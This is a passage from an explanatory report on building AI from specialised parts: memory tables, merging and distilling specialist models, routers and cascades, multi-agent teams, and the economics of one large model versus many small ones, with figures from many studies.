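It is still unclear whether the method works in much larger models, such as Mistral Large 4, which has 75 times as many parameters. The commercial incentive may also be limited. A hospital with one server could save memory by loading only the medical experts, but a provider whose customers ask about every subject would still have to load all the experts.

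### A separate memory

Cheng and colleagues divided a network by function. Their module, Engram, stores information about short sequences of tokens in a large table. Without such a table, a language model has to use several early layers to recognise that the tokens in "New South Wales" form one name. Since the answer is always the same, looking it up would take less computation.

Engram first treats variants of a token, such as capitalised and lower-case forms, as the same. It then applies a fixed formula to the last few tokens to obtain several row numbers, and retrieves the vectors stored in those rows. Several different sequences may share a row, and one phrase can have different meanings, so the module compares the retrieved vector with the network's current state. This comparison gives a weight α between 0 and 1:

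α = σ(h · k/√d).

Here h is the network's normalised state, k is a normalised vector computed from the retrieved information, d is the number of entries in each, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the retrieved information does not fit the context, α is close to zero and the information has little effect. Otherwise, the network adds it to its state and continues with attention and the experts.

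To find the best balance, Cheng and colleagues held total and active parameters fixed while moving some of the inactive parameters from the experts to the table. The loss fell until the table held about 20–25% of the inactive parameters, then rose. In models with 9.9 billion parameters, the loss fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109, so the experts and the table complement each other.

In a 27-billion-parameter model, Engram raised the MMLU score by 3.4 points over a mixture of experts with equal total parameters and computation. Although Engram was meant for memory, the gain was larger on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, at 5.0 points. On a test of finding several items in a long text, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 97.0%. Cheng and colleagues explain that the table relieves early layers of routine recall, which frees other parts of the network for reasoning, and lets attention concentrate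 on distant parts of the text.

The table also avoids much of the memory problem that experts create. The gate cannot pick an expert until earlier layers have produced the token's vector. Engram's row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can fetch the rows in advance from cheaper memory. Moving a table of 100 billion parameters out of the chips' fast memory slowed the model by less than 3%.

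DeepSeek, where most of the Engram researchers work, has since built the module into a model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Unsloth's guide to running the model, also titled *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, lists 196 billion parameters for Engram's table and 552 billion for the main network. The table holds about 27% of the inactive parameters, close to the best share in the small experiments. It can stay on a solid-state drive while the model runs. Unsloth compares the table to layers in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that also look up short token sequences, so the idea is not confined to DeepSeek.

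### Separate parts, joint training

EMO, Engram and standard mixtures of experts all train their parts together to reduce one prediction loss. Their success is good evidence for sparse computation, but it does not show whether developers could train the parts separately and get an equally good model. Experts exchange learned vectors, so an expert from one model would not normally work in another.

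Wang and colleagues tried a limited form of separate training. They took 32 experts out of EMO, fine-tuned them as a smaller model and put them back in place of the originals. The full model improved, but not to the level of the 32 experts working alone. These experts had spent nearly all their training with the other 96, so the experiment tested updating existing experts more than building new ones independently.

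## Training specialists apart and combining them in one model

Developers can also train several whole networks separately, each as a specialist, and combine them into one model before release. They can average the networks' parameters, use parts of each network as experts in a mixture-of-experts model, or train one student network to imitate them all. The specialists usually start as copies of the same pretrained model.

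### Averaging parameters

Suppose a developer copies a model with parameters θ₀ and fine-tunes each copy on a different task, which gives θ₁ to θₙ. Subtracting θ₀ from each copy leaves the changes that its task caused. Task arithmetic, one of several merging methods listed in *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (2026), adds these changes back to the original:

θ = θ₀ + λ · Σ (θᵢ − θ₀).

With λ = 1/n, the merged model's weights are the average of the specialists' weights. The merged model is no larger than one specialist and takes no more compute to run.

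Averaging works only because the copies start from the same pretrained model and keep most of its features in the same positions. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the network's function. Networks that start from different random parameters therefore tend to have similar features in different positions, and averaging them blends unrelated neurons.

The changes also have to be small. Suppose a signal passes through two connections of strength 1, so the network multiplies it by 1 × 1. One specialist raises the first strength to 1.1, and another raises the second by the same amount. The merged network multiplies the signal by 1.21, close to the 1.2 we get by adding the specialists' separate effects. If each had raised its strength to 10, adding the separate effects would give 19, but the merged network would multiply the signal by 100.

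Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, found that whether averaging worked depended on how the specialists were trained. They started with a general model of 7 billion parameters, which scored 31.3 across seven groups of tests, and trained copies of it for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Averaging copies that had received only post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) raised the score to 36.9. When the copies had also received mid-training, which is further pretraining on a large body of specialised text, the averaged model scored only 6.5. The researchers suggest that mid-training had moved the copies too far apart.

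The amount of extra pretraining can't be the whole explanation. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) averaged specialists that had each trained on 50 billion more tokens, and the result still beat the original model, by 39.6 to 36.9. But a plain average of three specialists keeps only a third of each one's change to the original weights, and this one lost most of what the mathematics specialist had learned, scoring 17.5 on mathematics where the specialist scored 50.4.

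Some developers now use merging as a first step. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes merging five specialists in images and text, then training the merged model further with the same specialists as its teachers.

### Joining specialists under a new gate

In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) trained several language models, each on a different kind of text, such as scientific or legal writing, without sharing updates between them. With the same amount of training compute, the set of specialists predicted text better than one ordinary model, in the fields they had trained on and in others. Sets of models trained on random portions of the data did poorly, so the benefit depended on specialisation.

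This method keeps several complete models. For each request, it usually picks a few of them and averages their predictions of the next token. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) combined the specialists into one network. It keeps each specialist's feed-forward networks as separate experts and averages the remaining parameters, such as those for attention. A new gate picks the experts for each token. Developers then train the combined model further on all the data, which requires bringing the data and the machines together.

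FlexOlmo removes that last step, so that organisations can contribute data they aren't allowed to share. Shi and colleagues first trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. Each data owner uses a copy to build a small mixture of two experts, both of which start as the public model's feed-forward networks. The owner trains one expert on private data and keeps the other expert and all the attention layers frozen, so every owner's expert learns to work alongside the same public model.

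The gate's design also lets owners train its parts separately. It gives expert i the score

rᵢ · x + bᵢ,

where x is the token's vector, rᵢ is a list of numbers that belongs to that expert alone, and bᵢ is a negative constant. The owner sets rᵢ at first to the average vector of some of its own documents, then adjusts it during training. To assemble the full model, someone stacks these lists. The constant bᵢ is needed because each expert has competed only with the public one, never with the other owners' experts. It makes an expert beat the public one by a clear margin before the gate picks it.

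Shi and colleagues simulated the private datasets with text they could obtain themselves. The table gives results for a version with public text, mathematics, code and educational text. The average covers 24 tasks.

| Model | Average | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics specialist | 42.5 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
| Code specialist | 27.5 | 6.0 | 22.4 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
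| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, same computation, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, same data, twice the computation | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

FlexOlmo achieved about three-quarters of the improvement from joint training on the same data. It matched the mathematics specialist but did worse than the code specialist on code. Training the experts without the frozen public partner lowered the average substantially, to 38.8. The abstract reports an average relative gain of 41% over the public model, but the averages in the paper's two main tables rise by only 30% and 24%.

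These experts are modules by the standard of replaceability. An owner can withdraw by removing its expert and the matching list in the gate, without any retraining, because no other expert has trained on that owner's data. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little elsewhere.

Sharing an expert still leaks a little of its training data. Shi and colleagues prompted models with the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted how many the models reproduced almost exactly. The rate was 1.6% for the mathematics specialist and 0.7% for FlexOlmo, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on the data. The researchers recommend adding privacy protection when training on sensitive records.

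### Separate experts after pretraining

The FlexOlmo recipe failed when Morrison and colleagues applied it to post-training. Tool use requires new tokens that mark a tool call, and a specialist with frozen shared layers never learned them. It scored 20.3 on tool use, against 46.4 when the relevant layers could change. Reinforcement learning also required changes to attention. Their method, BAR, therefore unfreezes more of the shared layers at each stage and averages them afterwards. It then trains only the gate, on 5% of the fine-tuning data.

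The combined model scored 49.1. Retraining one ordinary network on all the fields gave 47.8 without mid-training and 50.5 with it. The comparison favours BAR because all five of its experts run for every token. Judging by FlexOlmo's size, each extra expert adds about 4.3 billion parameters, so the combined model has about 24 billion, compared with 7 billion for an ordinary network. The combined model's score fell to 38.8 when only two experts ran.

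BAR's main advantage comes when developers update the model. Replacing the code expert with one trained on newer data raised the code score by 16.5 points and changed the score on every other group of tests by no more than 2 points. Developers can keep whichever version of an expert works better, which is the option Baldwin and Clark valued in modular design. Adding fields also takes less training. If each field takes one unit to train, a developer who adds four in turn and retrains on everything each time uses 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units. Training separate experts uses 4 units, plus a small amount for the gate.

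The combined model scored 38.7 on chat, down from the original model's 48.9, a bigger loss than retraining caused. The abstract's claim that updates cause "no degradation to existing domains" therefore holds only among the added experts. The experts also depend on the model they were built from, so upgrading that model means retraining all of them.

### Teaching one student

Distillation trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another. In the simplest version, the specialists write answers and developers fine-tune a single model on them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes using this method with specialists in six fields: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agentic tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. (In agentic tasks, a model works through many steps with tools.) Each specialist started from the same pretrained model and went through large-scale reinforcement learning.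 Models trained on the specialists' answers performed "only marginally below" them, and further reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks effectively closed the gap.

A student that studies only finished answers gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and a specialist assesses every token of it. If the student gave a token probability p and the specialist would have given it q, the training signal is

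log(q/p).

When p is 0.5, a q of 0.9 gives a signal of about +0.6 and training makes the token more likely, while a q of 0.1 gives a signal of about −1.6 and training makes it less likely. Reinforcement learning often gives one score for a whole answer, which gives much less information about where the answer went wrong.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes specialists for search, coding, general tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. The table covers the seven tests on which the best teacher was a separately trained model. On five other tests, the best teacher was an earlier version of the student.

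| Test | Student before | Best specialist | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (competition mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service with tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecoms | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
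| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student beat the best specialist on five of these tests, mostly by less than a point. On web search it closed only about a third of the gap. Its creative writing score fell 3.9 points from its earlier level, so the report goes too far in claiming that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance "across all domains". By default, Xiaomi combined the teachers' signal with ordinary rewards, which may explain some of the gains.

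*MOPD* (2026) compares multi-teacher on-policy distillation with its main alternatives on a model with 30 billion parameters. The alternatives included weight merging and reinforcement learning on all fields, either at once or one after another. Distillation closed 91–95% of the gap between student and specialist in every field, and scored 5.5 points higher than the next-best method on a normalised scale.

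Other developers have adopted variants. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing the previous version's mixed reinforcement learning with distillation from more than ten teachers. DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, because comparing only the chosen token made training noisy and often unstable. *Motif 3* (2026) describes using seven specialists and comparing only the chosen token. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, each "neither balanced nor deployable alone". *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training on one field after another, with a round of distillation partway through to recover performance lost along the way. *MOPD-Router* (2026) also lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained with this method.

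Distillation also needs the teacher and student to share an origin. Models with different vocabularies can't be compared token by token, and in the *MOPD* experiments, teachers with the same origin as the student were critical for stable training. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) adds that a teacher is harder to learn from when its likely next tokens differ from the student's.

Teachers can also disagree with one another, as *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) notes, so training specialists apart may only postpone interference until they are combined. A teacher may be wrong even in its own field, so *Learn from Whoever Is Right* (2026) proposes checking the teachers' answers before choosing which one the student should follow.

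### Why developers separate the work

The strongest reason to train specialists apart may now be that reinforcement learning needs different settings in different fields. DeepSeek found that training on mathematics often benefits from a weak penalty, or none, for drifting from the starting model, while other fields need a stronger one. Some fields also lack suitable rewards. Morrison and colleagues had none for safety, and argue that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code can erode earlier safety training.

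Separate training also lets teams work in parallel, on different hardware and schedules. *MOPD* and *Train Separately, Merge Together* both present this as an advantage, though neither measures how much development time it saves.

Private data is a firmer barrier to joint training. A hospital that may not release its records can't join an ordinary training run, so training a specialist separately is useful to it even if the results are somewhat worse.

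Slow links between data centres are another reason to train specialists separately. Suppose two sites jointly train a 7-billion-parameter model and exchange updates after every batch. At two bytes per parameter, each exchange is 14 gigabytes, which takes nearly two minutes on a link of one gigabit per second. Training on 50 billion tokens in batches of 4 million requires 12,500 exchanges, or about 16 days of waiting. If each site trains its own specialist instead, it sends its result only once. Large companies have much faster links, so this matters more to groups that want to pool scattered machines.

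Wang and colleagues, who built EMO, object to dividing training into fixed fields such as mathematics or biology, as Branch-Train-MiX and FlexOlmo do. They argue that this restricts what a model can learn and so limits its overall performance. Labels can be ambiguous, and a new subject may fit none of them. FlexOlmo scored 3.7 points below a model trained jointly on the same data, which is consistent with their argument, but the joint model also used twice the computation.

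*Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024) describes a version of Branch-Train-Merge that finds the fields by automatic clustering, so people don't have to choose them. With private data, however, the boundaries depend on who owns the data, and a better division of subjects would not help an organisation that can't share its records.

Narrow training can weaken a specialist even in its own field. Morrison and colleagues' mathematics expert scored 33.6 on mathematics when they fine-tuned it on mathematics alone, and 41.9 when they mixed in general examples. Developers also still train models on many fields together. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on Xiaomi's newer series, emphasises reinforcement learning at a larger scale across code, general, visual and cyber tasks.

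### What the user receives

A model built from separately trained specialists is not necessarily modular. FlexOlmo's experts remain separate after assembly, so an owner can still withdraw one. A distilled student model, however, has no part that corresponds to a particular teacher. It may develop specialised neurons, as Han and colleagues found in other language models, but developers who want to improve its mathematics have to train it again.

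Developers have good reasons to merge the specialists before release. *Learn from Whoever Is Right* points out that keeping a pool of specialist teachers adds overhead and that requests cross fields. Its single student model could outperform three specialists that each answered questions in their own field. When Shi and colleagues sent each question to a single specialist, this approach scored at most 40.8, compared with 47.8 for FlexOlmo.

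DeepSeek-V4 also does jobs that chatbots commonly give to a small extra model, such as deciding whether a question needs a web search. This avoids processing the conversation twice, because the main model has already processed it. DeepSeek therefore uses more than ten specialists to build a product with fewer separate models than before.

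## Systems that divide work among several models

Developers can keep several complete models and divide the work among them while the system runs, instead of combining specialists into one model. This makes each model easy to replace, but every hand-over takes tokens and time and can lose information.

### Routers, cascades and orchestrators

A router sends each request to one of several models. Suppose it estimates the probability s that a given model will answer the request well. If a good answer is worth V and the model costs c to run, the router picks the model with the highest value of

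V·s − c.

Suppose a good answer is worth 20 cents, a small model costs 1 cent per request and a large one costs 5 cents. On an easy request, where the small model succeeds 90% of the time and the large one 98%, the small model is the better choice, with an average value after costs of 17 cents against 14.6. On a harder request, with success rates of 50% and 90%, the large model is better, at 13 cents against 9. The gate inside a mixture of experts selects experts in a similar way, but separately for every token and layer.

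A router like this has to judge how hard a request is before any model has tried it. A cascade gives every request to a cheap model first, checks the answer, and passes the request to an expensive model only if the answer fails the check. Its expected cost is

c_small + c_check + p · c_large,

where p is the probability of escalation. If the small model costs $0.20, the check $0.10 and the large model $1.00, a cascade that escalates 20% of requests costs $0.50 on average, half as much as always using the large model. It saves money as long as it escalates less than 70% of requests.

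Retries can eliminate the saving. Suppose the small model can never solve 60% of the tasks and always solves the rest first time. With one attempt per task, the cascade costs $0.90 per task on average. If it allows three attempts before escalating, each hard task costs 3 × $0.30 + $1.00 = $1.90, and the average rises to $1.26. Shivam's *AI agents are changing how companies choose which AI model* describes the same risk in commercial systems, where a small model may fail several times before a stronger one takes over.

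Retries save money when failures are random. If the small model had an independent 40% chance of success on every attempt at every task, allowing three attempts would lower the average cost to about $0.80. The check also has to be reliable, because if it accepts wrong answers, the cascade will be cheap but inaccurate. A computer can test whether a program runs correctly, but checking legal advice automatically is much harder.

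An orchestrator is a model that splits a job into pieces and hands them to other models or tools. It typically works as follows:

1. Read the request and make a plan.
2. Write instructions for each sub-task and choose a model or tool for it.
3. Run the sub-tasks, in parallel where none depends on another's result.
4. Read the results and return to step 2 if something is missing.
5. Combine the results into an answer.

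The models that carry out the sub-tasks are often agents, which call tools and base their next step on the results. Developers can combine these arrangements, for example by using a router to select a model for each of an orchestrator's sub-tasks.

### One model in several roles

Many multi-agent systems contain only one trained model. Their agents, such as a "researcher" and a "critic", are copies of the same network with different instructions, tools and background text. Because no part of such a system was trained as a specialist, its success is not evidence that separately trained specialists outperform a generalist.

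Copies of a model can still help one another because they read different text. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, uses one agent to write code and another to review it. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin submits, and that about 58% of them are severe. This works even when both agents run on the same model, and it works best when they share no context beforehand. After hours of work, the coder has a long history of instructions, commands and false starts, which makes its decisions worse. The reviewer starts with only the changes to the code. These are the company's own figures, and Yan gives no comparison with a single agent that clears its history and checks its own work.

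Agents that have the same information have less to offer one another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves that when all the agents receive the same evidence, exchanging messages cannot add information about the answer. Discussion may still help by giving the agents more computation, but a single agent could also use that computation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that teams are easiest to justify when their members differ, for example in their permissions, models, sensors or owners.

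Some companies do train specialised models. Santander, for instance, is moving from large general models towards small ones trained for particular banking tasks, according to The Paypers' *Santander optimises banking AI with NVIDIA*.

### Coordination or more computation

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 planned the research and gave parts of it to agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model. The system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. When asked to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, it split up the search and found the answers, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

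The team also used much more computation. Anthropic's agents use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they let the system use enough tokens on the problem. Teams have a clearer advantage in speed, because searching in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

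Researchers can separate the effect of coordination from the effect of extra computation by comparing a team with several independent answers from the same model. In one study that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-analysed, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote among the answers those agents gave before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate used more computation than the vote and was less accurate.

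A debate can cost as much as many independent answers. If K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads the others' latest messages before replying, the debate uses as many tokens as

k = KT + (T − 1)·K(K − 1)·r

independent answers. Here r is the length of an answer divided by the combined length of the prompt and the answer. If prompts and answers are equally long, r is ½, and a two-round debate among five agents costs as much as 20 independent answers.

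Across the nine studies in the audit, teams of models beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also included a baseline using several sampled answers. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared against that baseline. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points below baselines that used several samples or a matched budget.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with teams on questions that require connecting several facts. When both were allowed the same amount of thinking, single agents did at least as well as teams. Teams became competitive when a single agent made poor use of its context. This could help explain Anthropic's results, since its research tasks can involve more text than one agent can process at once.

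### Parallel and sequential tasks

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents worked alone, and the system joined their outputs. Decentralised agents debated one another, centralised agents worked under an orchestrator, and hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and direct messages between agents. The table gives average success rates. Three figures in the last column are calculated from rounded percentage changes.

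| Task | Single agent (%) | Best team (%) | Worst team (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | about 55 |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8 | 34.7 | about 21 |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9 | 66.4 | about 56 |
| Repairing software | 52.2 | 51.1 | 44.4 |
| Working in a command-line terminal | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 | 17.0 |

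Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read news about regulation while others study company filings and operations, and an orchestrator can combine their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft is harder to divide because it is a short sequence of dependent steps. Teams still assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and they used up their budget on messages. Averaged over all tasks and team types, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

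Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams equal budgets for reasoning. Centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall but had only a third as many successes per token, so the budgets seem to have excluded many of the tokens the teams used. With independent teams, the share of failed tasks rose from 53% to 63%. The paper also reports that these teams amplified errors 17.2 times, but that figure is an estimate of extra work in the logs rather than the increase in failures.

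The researchers also fitted an equation to predict when teams help. If z is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236·z.

This reaches zero when z is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Teams should help below that rate and hurt above it. In 15 of 16 further checks on software and terminal tasks, this rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent.

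The 45% threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second coefficient were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The second coefficient is also no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for correlation between results on the same set of tasks.

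There is still a plausible reason for strong agents to gain less. In a simple model from *PACE*, each round of discussion corrects a fraction a of wrong answers and spoils a fraction b of right ones. If agents are right with probability p, the round changes their accuracy by

(1 − p)·a − p·b,

which is negative when p is greater than a/(a + b). If discussion corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, the threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 60% accuracy improve to 66%, while agents that start at 90% fall to 84%. The model assumes that a and b stay the same for all agents. If better agents are less easily talked out of right answers, the threshold for them is higher.

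### What messages leave out

Cognition originally advised developers against using teams of agents. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) described two agents that split the job of copying the game Flappy Bird. One misinterprets its instructions and builds a background like Super Mario Bros., while the other builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. Giving both agents the full request doesn't solve the problem, because each still makes choices, such as the visual style, without access to the other's. Yan recommended using a single agent with one continuous history by default.

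Anthropic had similar trouble with vague instructions. When its lead agent asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one agent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 and two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic also found that most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can work on in parallel than research does. Developers also have to rewrite code whose parts do not fit together, while duplicate searches only waste tokens.

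In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested Kim and colleagues' 45% rule in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations, using mostly newer but small models. Each team consisted of three copies of one model: an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, an agent that used the database, and an agent that advised on company policy. With a shared limit on the tokens they could write, teams scored 28 percentage points lower than single agents on average. In the two settings where the rule predicted a benefit, they scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the token limit, teams in those settings at best matched single agents, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

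A design flaw could account for much of this loss. The orchestrator never saw the definitions of the database agent's tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but did not run it in the main experiment. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about the effects of a poor interface than about teams in general.

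Dividing the work sometimes saves tokens. *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026) reports that a single agent used about four times as many tokens as a team. In every interaction, the single agent's prompt contained the instructions for every role, while the team loaded only those it needed.

The best size for a team is also unclear. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the number of reasoning turns grew roughly as

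2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

where n is the number of agents. By this formula, ten agents would need about 157 turns, compared with an average of 7.2 for one agent. With a fixed budget, each agent would have little left for its own work. Yet one of the models they tested did best with seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents building web applications, although total use kept rising as the team grew. In *MonoScale* (2026), going from 10 to 20 agents raised accuracy on difficult multiple-choice questions from 19.9% to 23.4%. The added agents all used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the models as well as the number of agents may have contributed.

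### Commercial systems in 2026

NVIDIA's Switchyard is open-source software that picks a model for each call an agent makes. It can base its choice on what has happened so far, such as an error message. Shivam describes how a coding agent might use a strong model to understand a bug and a small one to change the code, then return to the strong model only if the tests fail. Switchyard also translates between OpenAI's and Anthropic's message formats, so developers can switch models without rewriting their software. NVIDIA claims that in its internal tests, Switchyard preserved the accuracy of a frontier model at about a third of the cost of using Claude Opus 4.8 alone.

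Microsoft trains small models for single fields. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, claims that MAI-Cyber-1-Flash beat Anthropic's Mythos by 12 percentage points on the cybersecurity test CyberGym at half the cost. Kobsik (2026) points out in *Microsoft AI bets on cheap specialist models instead of chasing the frontier* that this result required MDASH, a system that coordinates several models and still sends hard tasks to OpenAI's reasoning models. The score therefore does not show that the specialist could replace a general model. Kobsik reports that the AI company Sakana uses a similar approach in its product Fugu, where an orchestrator gives most work to cheaper specialists and reserves frontier models for hard cases.

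When GPT-4 was new, Raghu, Schmidt and Zaharia predicted in *Does one large model rule them all?* that specialised systems would win the most valuable work. They reasoned that even small improvements in quality matter for important work, that developers find those improvements by adding components for a particular job, and that companies with valuable private data will build their own systems. They expected general models to handle the many less valuable and less clearly defined tasks.

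Raghu's company offers some evidence for this view. Samaya AI (2026) reports that its system for investment research scored 56%, compared with 49.2% for Claude Fable 5, at half the cost. Another setting scored 50.8% at a quarter of the cost. Samaya also created the test, and an independent test could give a different result.

Developers can also adapt general models to a job without training them. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) describes a banking experiment in which each model had its own instructions, because different models can fail in different ways on the same prompt. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model. The cost figures exclude developers' time. The method requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones so, like a cascade, it is less useful where answers are hard to check.

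### Whether better models reduce the need for teams

Better models have already made some helper models unnecessary. In 2024, many large models were bad at editing code, so developers often had a large model describe the changes in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model could misread even slight ambiguities in the description. By mid-2025, according to Yan, a single model more often did both jobs. DeepSeek-V4 also absorbed small helper models.

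The supply-chain study found a similar pattern. Splitting the work among agents slightly improved the results of models without built-in reasoning but slightly worsened those of reasoning models. Yang and Shi could not tell whether a team's advantage generally rises or falls with the model's ability, because their estimate was too imprecise.

Stronger models are better at delegating. In 2025, Yan expected collaboration between agents to improve as single agents got better at communicating with people. Ten months later, he reported that models had become better at recognising their own limits and summarising their work for others. One Devin agent can now manage several others on a large project, but getting this to work took considerable effort. Managing agents gave overly detailed instructions and acted as if the other agents had the same information. Yan still recommends letting only one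 agent make changes while others review or advise, and he considers loosely organised swarms of agents mostly a distraction.

A weak model may be unable to identify when a task requires a stronger one. Cognition let its fast model SWE-1.5 query the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, but SWE-1.5 was bad at choosing when to query it and what to query it about. Its successor, SWE-1.6, did better, but not well enough for Cognition. Pairing Claude and GPT models worked well on the hardest problems. Both were general models, but they had different strengths, so the system could give each sub-task to whichever was better at it.

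Kim and colleagues had less success with mixed teams. Across 13 combinations tested on web research, centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams gained 2 points, largely because of their stronger members. These experiments mixed general models, so they provide little evidence about teams of models trained for different fields.

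Better models therefore seem to eliminate the need for helpers that make up for a particular weakness, such as poor code editing. Separate agents remain useful for searching in parallel or reviewing work with a fresh context, even when every agent runs on the same strong model. Price is another reason to delegate. Yan expects the most capable models to become too expensive for most everyday tasks, which would encourage developers to give routine work to cheaper ones.

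## What specialised models cost and when they pay

A company that builds a specialised model pays for data, training and testing before it can use the model. It recovers the money only if it uses the model enough and the model is cheaper to run than a general one or gives better answers. Whether AI will consist mostly of specialised models therefore depends on prices as well as on what the models can do.

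### From separate services to a shared base

Much of this debate started with Drexler's forecast in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected general ability to come from a growing collection of AI services, such as language translation, rather than from a single all-purpose agent. One of the services would be developing new ones, so the collection could grow until it covered nearly every task.

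In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) accepted that specialised AI services could replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built one system that could do them all. But he doubted that these services would stay competitive, because many complex tasks don't divide cleanly. For example, to write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He could not see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. He limited this objection to modules whose roles and interfaces people have to specify or understand.

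Ngo's other objection was about efficiency. People use mostly the same mental faculties for all their tasks. If AI services also need similar faculties, it is probably cheaper to build those once, in a single system.

Hanson, in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, was more sympathetic to Drexler. He compared AI services to firms, which tend to make a part themselves if it needs close coordination with the rest of their work, and otherwise do better to buy it. Marx expected a few giant firms to take over each industry, and most scholars today think he was wrong. Hanson suspected that people who expect one unified AI are making a similar mistake, and that systems of much larger scope will need more internal structure. His comparison depends on AI services being about as hard to coordinate as people are, which he did not try to measure.

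Drexler's report came out shortly before GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Critics later objected that it had overlooked foundation models, the large networks that developers pretrain once and then adapt to many tasks. Suppose a model trained from scratch costs C for each of n tasks. Separate training then costs nC in total. If developers instead build a shared base for B and adapt it to each task for a, the total is

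B + n·a.

If training a separate model for each task costs $100 million, training a shared base costs $1 billion, and adapting that base costs $1 million per task, separate models are cheaper for up to ten tasks. For 1,000 tasks, separate models cost $100 billion, while the shared approach costs $2 billion. The products can still be specialised, but they are adapted from a base that only a few companies can afford to train.

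In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler admits that he "had no idea" how strong and general language models could become, but maintains that the broader picture was right. In that picture, large models now act as orchestrators that direct smaller specialists, many of which are adapted copies of general models. The two sides are therefore closer than they were in 2019, but they still disagree about how much work will go to specialists, which depends largely on cost.

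### One large model or a hundred small ones

Drexler's main economic argument concerns the cost of training. The computation needed is proportional to the number of parameters N multiplied by the number of training tokens D. The best number of tokens also grows in proportion to N, so

cost ∝ N × D ∝ N².

A model with 500 billion parameters therefore takes as much computation to train as 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. The 100 models would have 5 trillion parameters in total, ten times as many as the single model, and each would need a tenth as much computation per token.

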